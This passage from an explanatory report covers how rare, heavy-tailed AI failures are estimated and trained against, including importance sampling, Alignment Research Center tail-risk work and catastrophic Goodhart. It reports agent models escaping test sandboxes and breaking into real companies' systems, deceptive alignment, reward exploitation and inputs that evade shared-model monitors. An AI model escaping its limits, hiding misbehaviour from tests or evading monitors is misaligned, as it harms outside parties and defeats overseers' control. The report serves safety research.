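The error can be much larger when the test lacks a kind of prompt that appears in deployment. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the line describes only the milder prompts. The 891 prompts that stood in for deployment usually contained at least one.

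The same problem occurred with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and scored each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, the largest about 120 times the size of the smallest, and the forecast was too low for all of them. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050. That is only about eight times as many prompts, so even a short extrapolation can be inaccurate.

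A better statistical method would not necessarily help. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can predict the scores on the rare ones.

### Changing the model instead of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the simple forecast works. They randomly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They use the first to forecast the highest scores in the second, adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error, and repeat with new splits.

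A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a version of the training that did not guard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower each score.

The main experiment was a game in which a small language model must never reveal a secret password in its instructions. On passwords not used in training, the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to leak less reduced it by a factor of less than 6, and so did correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model.

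However, both kinds of training also made the most likely leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely. At probabilities this small, it hardly matters whether the forecast is accurate. A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible is a more useful test. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets.

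The method had less of an advantage outside language. Schwarzer and Niekum also trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. When they also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors rose to 52 and 26.

Training against a score can make it less meaningful. The score in the password game depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

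The main remaining weakness is that the trained models were tested only on new examples of the kinds of prompt used in training. The forecast can still be too low if an attack was left out.

### Importance sampling with two harmful answers

Importance sampling replaces the original distribution with one that produces more failures, and then gives each failure a smaller weight. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model and q(x) its probability under an altered one, the weight is

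w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The tester draws k answers from the altered model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by k. On average, the result equals the original model's probability of a harmful answer, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible harmful answers, A and B, and that the tester draws 1,000 answers from the altered model.

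| Answer | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 | Sum of their weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 in a million | 10% | 0.00008 | 100 | 0.008 |
| B | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 | 100 | 0.002 |

The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000, which is the correct probability. The standard error is about 8% of this figure. A tester sampling from the original model would need about 17 million answers for the same precision.

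The estimate can be far off if altering the model makes a harmful answer rarer. Suppose there is a third harmful answer, C, which the original model gives once in 10,000 times and the altered model only once in a million. The true probability of harm is then 11 in 100,000. In 99.9% of tests, C doesn't occur among the 1,000 answers, and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000, 11 times too low. In the remaining tests, C occurs with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%, roughly 900 times too high.

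System B from the first section had the same problem, except that here the rare, enormous value is a weight rather than a loss. An estimate based on a lot of data from a badly chosen model can look convincing and still be wrong.

### Choosing prompts and choosing answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to this problem. They used small models that always chose the most probable next token, so the only randomness came from the prompts. They estimated how often a random prompt would lead to a particular token, using importance sampling to search for prompts that were likely to produce it.

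The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would probably find no example. Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and uses it to calculate how often the model would output the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate, but both did better than ordinary sampling.

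Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and sample the answers instead. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often but otherwise stays close to the original. This closeness matters because answers the original would practically never give contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

With 1,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues' estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers of the original model. Importance sampling needed a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as direct counting, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts. Its advantage was larger for rarer failures, so it may reduce the number of answers needed by a much larger factor for failures too rare to appear in 10,000 answers, but there was no direct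 count to check those estimates against.

They then used the method to study small changes in wording, having another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each. For a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest new one. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the same request worded differently.

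The two approaches can work together. Jones and colleagues' forecast needs an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and importance sampling can provide one that covers all harmful answers instead of a single chosen one. If F(t) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and made reliable predictions for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests. The result doesn't show that the predictions would work for new kinds of request.

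Outsiders usually can't apply this method to commercial models, since altering a model this way requires access to its internal parameters. Angell and colleagues also tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

### Estimating the probability of a failure nobody can find

Importance sampling still has to find failures, and some failures may have triggers that no search can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into an apparently random string of 256 bits. Suppose that a model fails only when the first 100 bits of the function's output for the prompt are all zero. Finding such a prompt would take about 2^100 guesses. But someone who understood how the model worked could treat the bits as coin flips and immediately estimate the probability of failure at 2^(−100).

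Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't depend on finding an input that makes the model fail. Developers usually reduce the risk of catastrophic behaviour by having a red team search for prompts that cause it, then training the model to behave well on those prompts. This can miss prompts that only users think of, and attackers may search harder than the red team did. A model with harmful aims might also deliberately behave well whenever it appears to be under test, which the Center calls deceptive alignment.

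A deceptive model would probably sometimes misjudge whether it was being tested. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour on test inputs would then be higher than a harmless model's, though perhaps far too low for a red team to find an example. An estimate of this probability would only have to be accurate enough to tell the two models apart.

The Center proposes to calculate this probability from the model's structure. Suppose that a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and that each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is

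0.01^20 = 10^(−40).

No amount of ordinary sampling could measure such a number. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a milder example with three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while waiting for all three conditions to occur together would take about 10^18.

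These calculations assume that the features are independent. If the 20 features always occurred together, the probability would be 1 in 100 instead of 10^(−40). The Center describes how its simplest methods could make this kind of mistake. A network might calculate the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and check whether the results match, which they always do. A method that models one layer of the network at a time can treat the two results as independent and put the probability of a match at 50%.

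When the Alignment Research Center published its proposal, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. It has since made progress on a simpler problem. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies basic networks with random parameters. Using as much computation as N ordinary samples, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

This is an advance over sampling, but the method relies on the parameters being random. Training gives a network structure that the method can't yet handle, so nobody can use it to test a language model. The Center expects extending the method to trained networks to be much harder. For now, importance sampling is the more practical choice for failures that a tester can provoke, and no method has been proven for the rest.

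### From failure probabilities to losses

These methods all estimate how likely a failure is but not how much harm it does, so they can't show whether the losses are fat-tailed. If one prompt in a million causes a coding agent to delete files, the expected loss depends on whether the files are old drafts or a hospital's only patient records.

An evaluator could estimate separate probabilities for failures that cost more than $1,000, more than $1 million and so on. This would give several points on the survival function of the losses, including some beyond the largest loss in the test. But the judge would have to predict how much an answer would cost, which is much harder than recognising that it is harmful.

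The test prompts also have to resemble the prompts the model receives in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, but note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, taking the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two collections of prompts can be nearly identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest prompts, if the deployment is large enough.

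Importance sampling over answers avoids part of this problem because it gives a separate estimate for each prompt, but the tester still has to choose the prompts.

### Tests that broke into real systems

Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because provoking severe failures may be dangerous. The danger is small when a failure is text that only a judge reads, but much greater when the model is an agent that can act through other software.

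In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were asked to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

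Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. A third, unreleased model broke into another company's application but stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real.

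Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Meta reported a similar case, also after a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

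These tests measured hacking ability and didn't use importance sampling. But Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards and told the models to attack something, so harmful behaviour was far more likely than in ordinary use. Anyone who studies rare failures with an agent altered to be less safe takes a similar risk. Anthropic thinks a closed environment would have prevented the four incidents in its tests, but OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment.

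The circumstances behind the failure in six of 141,006 runs were rare, but the failure was likely once they arose. When Anthropic recreated them in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had not detected this risk in its checks before release. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so it had no earlier cases to extrapolate from.

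## Learning methods for heavy-tailed losses

Researchers call two kinds of learning method "robust". One kind keeps a few extreme values in the data from distorting what a system learns, while the other trains the system to avoid causing extreme losses. These aims can conflict, because the first kind gives extreme losses less weight than an ordinary average does and the second gives them more.

### Averages that one loss can't ruin

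Suppose that a system has caused fifteen losses, and that an analyst splits them at random into five blocks of three.

| Block | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 400 | 135 |
| 4 | 6, 2, 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The ordinary average is 29.8, and most of it comes from the loss of 400. The median-of-means estimate is the median of the five block averages, which is 4. If the largest loss were 4,000 instead of 400, the ordinary average would rise to about 270, but the median-of-means estimate would still be 4.

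A truncated mean caps or drops values beyond a cutoff. With a cap of 10, the loss of 400 counts as 10 and the estimate is 3.8. In *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) analyse a version that uses half of the data to set the cutoffs and averages the other half.

Catoni's estimator, named after the statistician who proposed it, shrinks large deviations instead. The ordinary average is the value y at which the deviations x − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimate is the y that solves

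ψ(a(x₁ − y)) + … + ψ(a(x_n − y)) = 0,

where ψ(z) = ln(1 + z + z²/2) for positive z, and ψ(−z) = −ψ(z). Small deviations count almost in full, but large ones count only through their logarithm. With a = 0.1, the estimate for the fifteen losses is about 8.3, and it rises only to about 12 if the largest loss is 4,000.

All three estimators come with a guarantee that requires only a finite variance. For the median of means, the proof is short. A block of m losses has an average within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of k block averages can be further away only if at least half of the blocks are, which happens with probability at most e^(−k/8). With about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, the error is therefore at most

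σ √(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The corresponding bound for the ordinary average is σ/√(nδ), and for some distributions the average is almost that bad. The table compares the guarantees for large samples, in units of σ/√n.

| Chance of a larger error | Ordinary average | Median of means | Truncated mean | Catoni's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 29 | 2.7 |
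| 1% | 10 | 12 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 15 | 38 | 3.9 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 21 | 51 | 5.4 |

These are proven upper limits on the error, and typical errors are smaller. At the 5% level, the median of means has a worse guarantee than the ordinary average. It becomes useful when large errors must be very unlikely, as in a program that makes thousands of estimates and acts on each. Catoni's estimator has the best guarantee, but the analyst needs to know the variance or an upper bound on it. The analyst also has to choose δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no single estimator can give this kind of guarantee at widely different values of δ for every distribution with a finite variance.

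The guarantee weakens if the variance is infinite. If only moments up to order 1 + ε are finite, with ε between 0 and 1, the error of the median of means shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)), and no estimator can do better for all such distributions. For Pareto losses with α = 1.5, this is close to n^(−1/3), the same rate as for the ordinary average. So these estimators make very large errors less likely, but they still need enormous samples.

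### Taleb's objection

Taleb criticizes robust statistics. He argues that a measure that hardly changes after an extreme event may be uninformative, and that removing outliers discards information about the expected loss. He accepts checking whether an outlier is genuine, since a clerical error is not evidence about the tail.

We can't tell from the fifteen losses above how often a loss of about 400 occurs, and which estimate of the mean is better depends on that. If it occurs once in fifteen losses, the true mean is about 30 and the median of means, 4, is far too low. If it occurs only once in 10,000, the true mean is about 3.4, and 4 is a much better estimate than the sample mean of 29.8.

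The reply to Taleb is that the newer estimators target the true mean, including the contribution of the extremes, and have proven error bounds. *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* (2009) contrasts its approach, which allows every extreme value to be genuine, with classical robust statistics, which treats a sample as a mixture of good data and contamination.

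Such a bound is almost uninformative for System B, the invented system whose errors each cause a loss of 1, except for one in 100,000 that causes a loss of 900,000. The true mean loss per error is 10. In a test with 1,000 errors, the median of means is practically always 1, even if the enormous loss occurs, because it affects only one block. The theorem holds, but with σ at about 2,850, its guarantee at the 5% level allows the estimate to be off by about 880. A tester who estimated σ from the sample would usually get zero and wrongly conclude that the estimate was exact.

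The bound on σ therefore has to come from outside the sample. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) cites a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage, which implies that informative inference about a mean requires assuming more than that moments exist.

Taleb's objection is even stronger for fat-tailed losses with infinite variance. For the earlier Pareto losses with α = 1.1 and a true mean of 1, the ordinary average of 1,000 losses is typically about 0.55. Splitting them into blocks of 100 and taking the median of the block averages makes the estimate worse. Most block averages are too low, and their median is about 0.45.

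Taleb's alternative is to estimate α and calculate the mean from it. If the losses are exactly Pareto and m is known, 1,000 losses give an estimate of α with a standard error of about 0.035. An estimate one standard error too high gives a mean of 0.76, and one that is one standard error too low gives 1.49. This method is better than either average, but it relies on the power law continuing beyond the data. It fails completely for system B, because a sample in which every loss is 1 contains no evidence of a tail.

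The newer estimators are a good choice when the variance is finite and we have a trustworthy bound on it. Without such a bound, we can mistake stable estimates for accurate ones.

### What heavy tails cost a learner that has to choose

The same estimators are useful in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and observes only the reward of the one it chose. A loss counts as a negative reward. The learner's regret is the expected reward it would have received by always choosing the best option, minus the expected reward it did receive. If one option's expected reward is 0.1 lower than the best option's and the learner chooses it 2,000 times, those choices add 200 to its regret.

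*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) studies a learner that calculates a robust estimate of each option's mean reward, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and chooses the option with the highest total. The allowance shrinks as the learner tries the option more often. It is set so that, in round t, the chance of an estimate being off by more than the allowance is at most 1/t². By round 1,000 this limit is one in a million, and at that level the guarantee for the ordinary average is nearly useless.

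Suppose that rewards have finite moments of order 1 + ε, and that an option's mean is lower than the best one's by Δ. That option then adds regret of at most about a constant times

(1/Δ)^(1/ε) × ln n

over n rounds. Bubeck and colleagues also prove that, in general, no learner can improve on this dependence on Δ. If the variance is finite, ε is 1 and the regret grows in the same way as for bounded rewards. Halving Δ doubles the bound in that case, but quadruples it when ε is 0.5 and multiplies it by 1,024 when ε is 0.1.

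The proof uses two options that usually give no reward and occasionally give a fixed one. The better option gives the reward twice as often. With Δ = 0.1, the mean rewards are 0.2 and 0.1 in every row of this table.

| ε | Payment | Chance, better option | Chance, worse option | Required trials of the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4% | 2% | 158 × ln n |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 809 × ln n |
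| 0.1 | 9.8 million | 1 in 49 million | 1 in 98 million | 318 million × ln n |

For large n, the last column applies to any learner that performs well on all problems of this kind. Over a million rounds, it implies roughly 2,200 trials of the worse option in the first row and 11,000 in the second, for regrets of about 220 and 1,100. In the third row, neither option would probably pay anything in a million rounds, so the learner would have no basis for choosing between them.

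A truncated mean is quick to update after each reward, while Catoni's estimator needs all past rewards in memory. Setting the learner's allowance also requires ε and a bound on the moment. In *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023) prove that a learner not given these values can't achieve the same worst-case guarantees without some further assumption.

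Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, propose such an assumption about the best option. An event with probability p has typically not occurred after about 1/p trials. They require that any such event contribute no more to the average reward than a constant multiple of the ordinary sampling error after that many trials. A learner that knows the constant and the largest p the condition covers can then adapt to tails of unknown heaviness. Without the condition, a learner that limits its exploration in the usual way has regret that grows as a power of the number of trials n, rather than as log n.

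A version of the condition covers Pareto rewards if α isn't too close to 1, because their moderately large values give some warning of the larger ones. Rewards that followed the pattern of system B would violate the condition, because all the rewards except the extreme ones are identical and so give no warning.

Not knowing the moment parameters matters less if a learner can observe the losses of options it did not choose. In the setting of *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026), the learner sees every option's loss in each round, and an adaptive method attains the best possible worst-case rate without knowing those parameters.

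Do and Nguyen need their condition only to handle hidden gains. A learner that misses an option's rare gains may abandon the best option and never discover its mistake. If it misses an option's rare losses, it keeps choosing that option until the losses occur, and only then changes its estimate. Learning this way is acceptable when the losses are small but poor when they are disastrous. Low regret does not rule out such disasters, because it describes average performance.

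### Training on the worst runs

Methods with the second aim change the quantity that training minimises. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward, and its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Developers usually train the policy to minimise the average loss over all runs, but they can instead minimise the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst fraction p of runs.

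The standard method samples N runs and estimates the gradient of the expected shortfall as

1/(pN) × the sum, over the worst pN runs, of (L − v) × ∇ ln π.

Here L is the loss of a run, v is the value at risk, and ∇ ln π is the change in the policy's parameters that would make the run's actions more probable. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the worst runs become rarer.

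*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method discards 95% of runs at p = 5%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective sample size as the tail fraction times the number of runs, so a batch of 1,000 runs provides about 50 useful ones at p = 5% and only one at p = 0.1%. If the losses are fat-tailed, one run may dominate the update even at p = 5%.

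Discarding the good runs also means the program can't learn from them. If all the worst runs are equally bad, the gradient is zero and learning stops.

Mead and colleagues keep every run but count any loss below a level c as exactly c. This works because the expected shortfall equals the smallest value, over all c, of

c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/p.

For a fixed c, minimising this expression is the same as minimising the average of max(L, c). The right c is the value at risk of the best policy, which nobody knows beforehand, so the program estimates it during training.

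One test of the method used a maze in which the short route to the target passes a guard. The guard is present in 20% of runs and imposes a random penalty that averages 32. The short route is better on average, but its average loss in the worst 5% of runs is about 54. On the long route, the value at risk at 5% is less than 4. The new method learned to take the long route in all six training runs, the standard method in none of six, and an improved version of the standard method in two of six.

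The result depended strongly on the lowest value the program allowed for the cap. In the mazes, the theoretically recommended value did worse than a more lenient one, apparently because it led the program to settle on the short route before it found the long one. The experiment shows that the method uses data well, but it doesn't test the method on fat-tailed losses, because the guard's cost follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail.

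Other recent work also tries to get more from the same number of runs. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds updates based on quantiles, so that all the runs contribute. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) covers measuring the expected shortfall of a fixed policy. If a tester can query the steps of a workflow separately, its method uses most of the test budget on the steps whose uncertainty matters most for the tail. These methods reduce waste, but none can provide information about a kind of loss that never occurs in the data.

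### Tilted losses and worst-group training

A tilted loss replaces the average with

(1/t) × ln of the average of e^(tL),

where t is a number the developer chooses. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. During training, the weight of each example is proportional to e^(tL). The table shows the effect on four examples with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10.

| t | Tilted loss | Weight of the largest loss |
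|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 0.008% |
| −0.1 | 3.5 | 13% |
| 0 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 43% |
| 1 | 8.6 | 99.9% |

A negative t keeps one extreme example from dominating what the system learns, and can make the system ignore its largest losses. A positive t concentrates training on the worst examples, sometimes almost exclusively.

When t is positive, the average of e^(tL) is the moment generating function, which by definition is infinite for every heavy-tailed loss. The average over a sample is still finite, but it depends mostly on the largest loss and keeps growing as the sample does. Tilting is therefore better suited to bounded losses, such as a limited penalty for each wrong answer.

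Worst-group training divides the examples into known groups and minimises the highest group average:

minimise the largest of (average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, …).

Suppose a driverless car makes 95% of its trips by day and 5% by night. One version of its software has an average loss of 1 by day and 20 by night, and another has 3 by day and 6 by night. The overall averages are 1.95 and 3.15, so the first version is better by the objective of ordinary training. The second is better by the objective of worst-group training, because its worst group average is 6 rather than 20.

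This approach suits a long tail of situations if someone has labelled the groups. It works less well for a fat tail of losses, because a group average can hide a rare, enormous loss just as an overall average can. Small groups also provide few examples. If night trips were 0.1% of the data, a batch of 1,000 trips would contain about one.

Expected shortfall offers some of the same protection without group labels. No group that makes up at least 5% of cases can have an average loss above the expected shortfall at 5%. Smaller groups can, so the developer still has to choose the smallest group size to protect.

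Schwarzer and Niekum note that all three approaches can lower a model's highest risk scores but, unlike forecastability training, don't aim to make those scores predictable.

### Extreme value theory in safe reinforcement learning

Developers of robots often want to maximise a reward while keeping a separate cost, such as collisions, below a limit. Many methods apply the limit to the average cost, which allows individual runs to exceed it by a lot. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a margin based on the tail. They take the samples whose cost is above the average, fit a generalised Pareto law to the excesses, and require that

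average cost + (β/ξ) × [(1 − r)^(−ξ) − 1] ≤ limit.

Under the fitted distribution, a fraction 1 − r of the excesses are larger than the second term. A fatter tail produces a larger margin, so the policy has to be more cautious. The program also revisits extreme experiences more often during training.

Gao and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or to move without exceeding a speed limit. Their method brought the cost below the cost limit of 25 and kept it there. A method that constrains only the average exceeded the cost limit in one of the navigation tasks, and one that calculates expected shortfall from a normal approximation exceeded it in two tasks. The new method's rewards were comparable to those of the average-based method.

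The learning curves behind the claim of zero violations show average costs, and the corresponding theorem guarantees that the expected cost stays within the limit. Individual runs could still have exceeded that limit.

The fitted tail is also uncertain, because the main experiments used only 20 samples for each fit. With 20 excesses and a true ξ of 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.34. Using the average cost as the threshold is also a problem, because extreme value theory justifies the generalised Pareto law only above a high threshold.

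To get more data, Gao and colleagues reuse samples from earlier policies, multiplying each cost by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. A cost of 100 that is now half as likely enters the fit as a cost of 50. Importance sampling would count it as half an observation of 100, which gives the same mean but a different tail. The experiments are decent evidence that a margin above the average makes training safer, but much weaker evidence that the method estimates the tail correctly.

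### Limits that don't require an estimate of the tail

Where no reliable estimate exists, Taleb advises taking risks only if the maximum loss is bounded. Such a bound also provides the outside information the robust estimators require, because if no action can cause a loss above M, the standard deviation is at most M/2, whatever the distribution. With M = $1,000 and 10,000 recorded losses, Catoni's estimator is within about $16 of the true mean with 99% confidence.

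The cap has to limit the harm itself, as a spending limit does. A training program that records every loss above $1,000 as $1,000 leaves the harm unchanged and removes its full size from the data the learner uses, which is what Taleb objects to.

Reversible actions are particularly useful to learners, who can try a bad one without lasting damage. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, recommend deliberately stress-testing a system throughout its use, in simulations or small trials where failures are recoverable. They argue that static tests can't keep up with a changing environment and that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems.

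Their recommendation is sensible, but the theorem they rely on doesn't justify the word "inevitable". It proves that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken model of the world that leads to disastrous choices, but not that a given system has such a model. Also, a learner can learn about unrecoverable failures from recoverable ones only if the two have similar causes.

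Engineers in several industries use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI. The developer lists unacceptable outcomes, divides the deployment into subsystems, and argues that no subsystem is likely to cause such an outcome alone. The developer then argues that interactions between subsystems are also unlikely to cause one. The acceptable probability should be lower for more extreme outcomes.

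One kind of argument in their framework relies on restrictions rather than good behaviour. It assumes that some models and users will pursue the most harmful strategy available, and testers try to show that the restrictions would stop such attempts. This avoids estimating how often a model misbehaves, but it depends on the testers being about as inventive as the people or models they imitate.

Redundancy, such as having several monitors check every action, works well only if the monitors fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of k monitors misses a dangerous action with probability 1%, independently of the others, and that there is also a 0.1% chance of a shared fault that makes all of them miss it. The probability that every monitor misses the action is

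0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01^k.

The chance that every monitor fails is about 1.1% with one monitor, 0.11% with two and 0.10% with three. Without the shared fault, all three would fail together only once in a million times. Adding more copies brings almost no improvement, because the shared fault remains.

Monitors built on the same language model are likely to share faults, so an input that gets past one may get past them all. If the agent also runs on that model, the input that causes a dangerous action may also keep the monitors from detecting it. A spending limit in ordinary code is a better second check because no prompt wording can make it approve a payment above the limit.

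## Optimising a reward whose errors are heavy-tailed

Training a learner to avoid extreme losses works only if its objective measures those losses correctly. Developers of language models have no formula for a good answer, so they train a second model to score answers, and some of its scores are wrong. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a learner can get an enormous average score from a few badly overrated answers. Because these extreme values are rewards rather than losses, training pushes the learner toward them.

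### Reward models and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The score differs from what people actually want, a problem called reward misspecification. It can be written as

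U = V + X,

where U is the measured reward, V is the true value of the answer and X is the error. (X stood for a loss in earlier sections.)

The reward model learned from answers like those of the original language model, so its scores are probably most reliable for such answers. Developers therefore penalise the trained model for departing from the original. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

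KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the trained and the original model. Training then maximises E[U] − β × KL, and the developer chooses β. The divergence is zero if the models are identical. A model that gives only the better half of its original answers has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, and one that gives only the best 1% has a divergence of 4.6.

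### A gain of 200 for almost nothing

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty fails if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the original model. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high expected measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

Suppose that the original model's rewards follow a Pareto distribution with m = 1 and α = 2, so their mean is 2. A reward above one million has probability 10^(−12), and such rewards average two million. A new policy raises this probability to 10^(−4) and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour alone. Its expected reward rises by about

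10^(−4) × 2,000,000 = 200.

The KL divergence has one term for the answers that became more likely and one for the rest:

10^(−4) × ln(10^(−4)/10^(−12)) + (1 − 10^(−4)) × ln(1 − 10^(−4)) ≈ 0.0018 − 0.0001 = 0.0017.

The probability of the extreme answers grew by a factor of 100 million, but their contribution to the divergence is only the logarithm of that factor, about 18, multiplied by the tiny new probability.

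If rewards are instead exponential with a mean of 1, the largest gain for any given KL divergence comes from stretching the distribution to a larger mean μ, which gives a divergence of μ − 1 − ln μ. A divergence of 0.0017 then raises the mean reward by only 0.06. The table gives the same comparison for other thresholds t, with the new probability always set to 100/t.

| Threshold t | Original probability | New probability | Gain, Pareto | KL cost | Gain for the same cost, exponential |
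|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^(−8) | 10^(−2) | 200 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 10^(−12) | 10^(−4) | 200 | 0.0017 | 0.06 |
| 100 million | 10^(−16) | 10^(−6) | 200 | 0.00002 | 0.007 |
| 10 billion | 10^(−20) | 10^(−8) | 200 | 0.0000003 | 0.0007 |

The general proof works the same way. Raising the chance of a reward above t to c/t adds at least about c to the expected reward and costs at most about

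(c/t) × ln(1/S(t)).

For an exponential reward with mean 1, ln(1/S(t)) equals t, so the penalty stays near c for any large t. For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/S(t)) becomes negligible compared with t as t grows, so the penalty goes to zero. If c grows slowly with t, the expected reward goes to infinity while the penalty still goes to zero.

Such a policy gains almost no true value if V is light-tailed, because a small KL divergence can move the mean of V only slightly. If V is normal, a divergence of d moves its mean by at most √(2d) standard deviations, or 0.06 standard deviations in the example. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This part of their argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

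A language model outputs tokens rather than rewards, so the proof must also show that a model can produce the required reward distribution. The policy multiplies the original probability of each text by a factor that depends only on the text's reward, so its KL divergence from the original model equals the divergence between the new and original reward distributions. A model that writes one token at a time can produce any distribution over finished texts, including this one.

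It would also be hard to detect. The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that the policy nearly always behaves exactly like the original model. In the example, a tester who sampled 1,000 answers would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one extreme answer.

### Light-tailed errors

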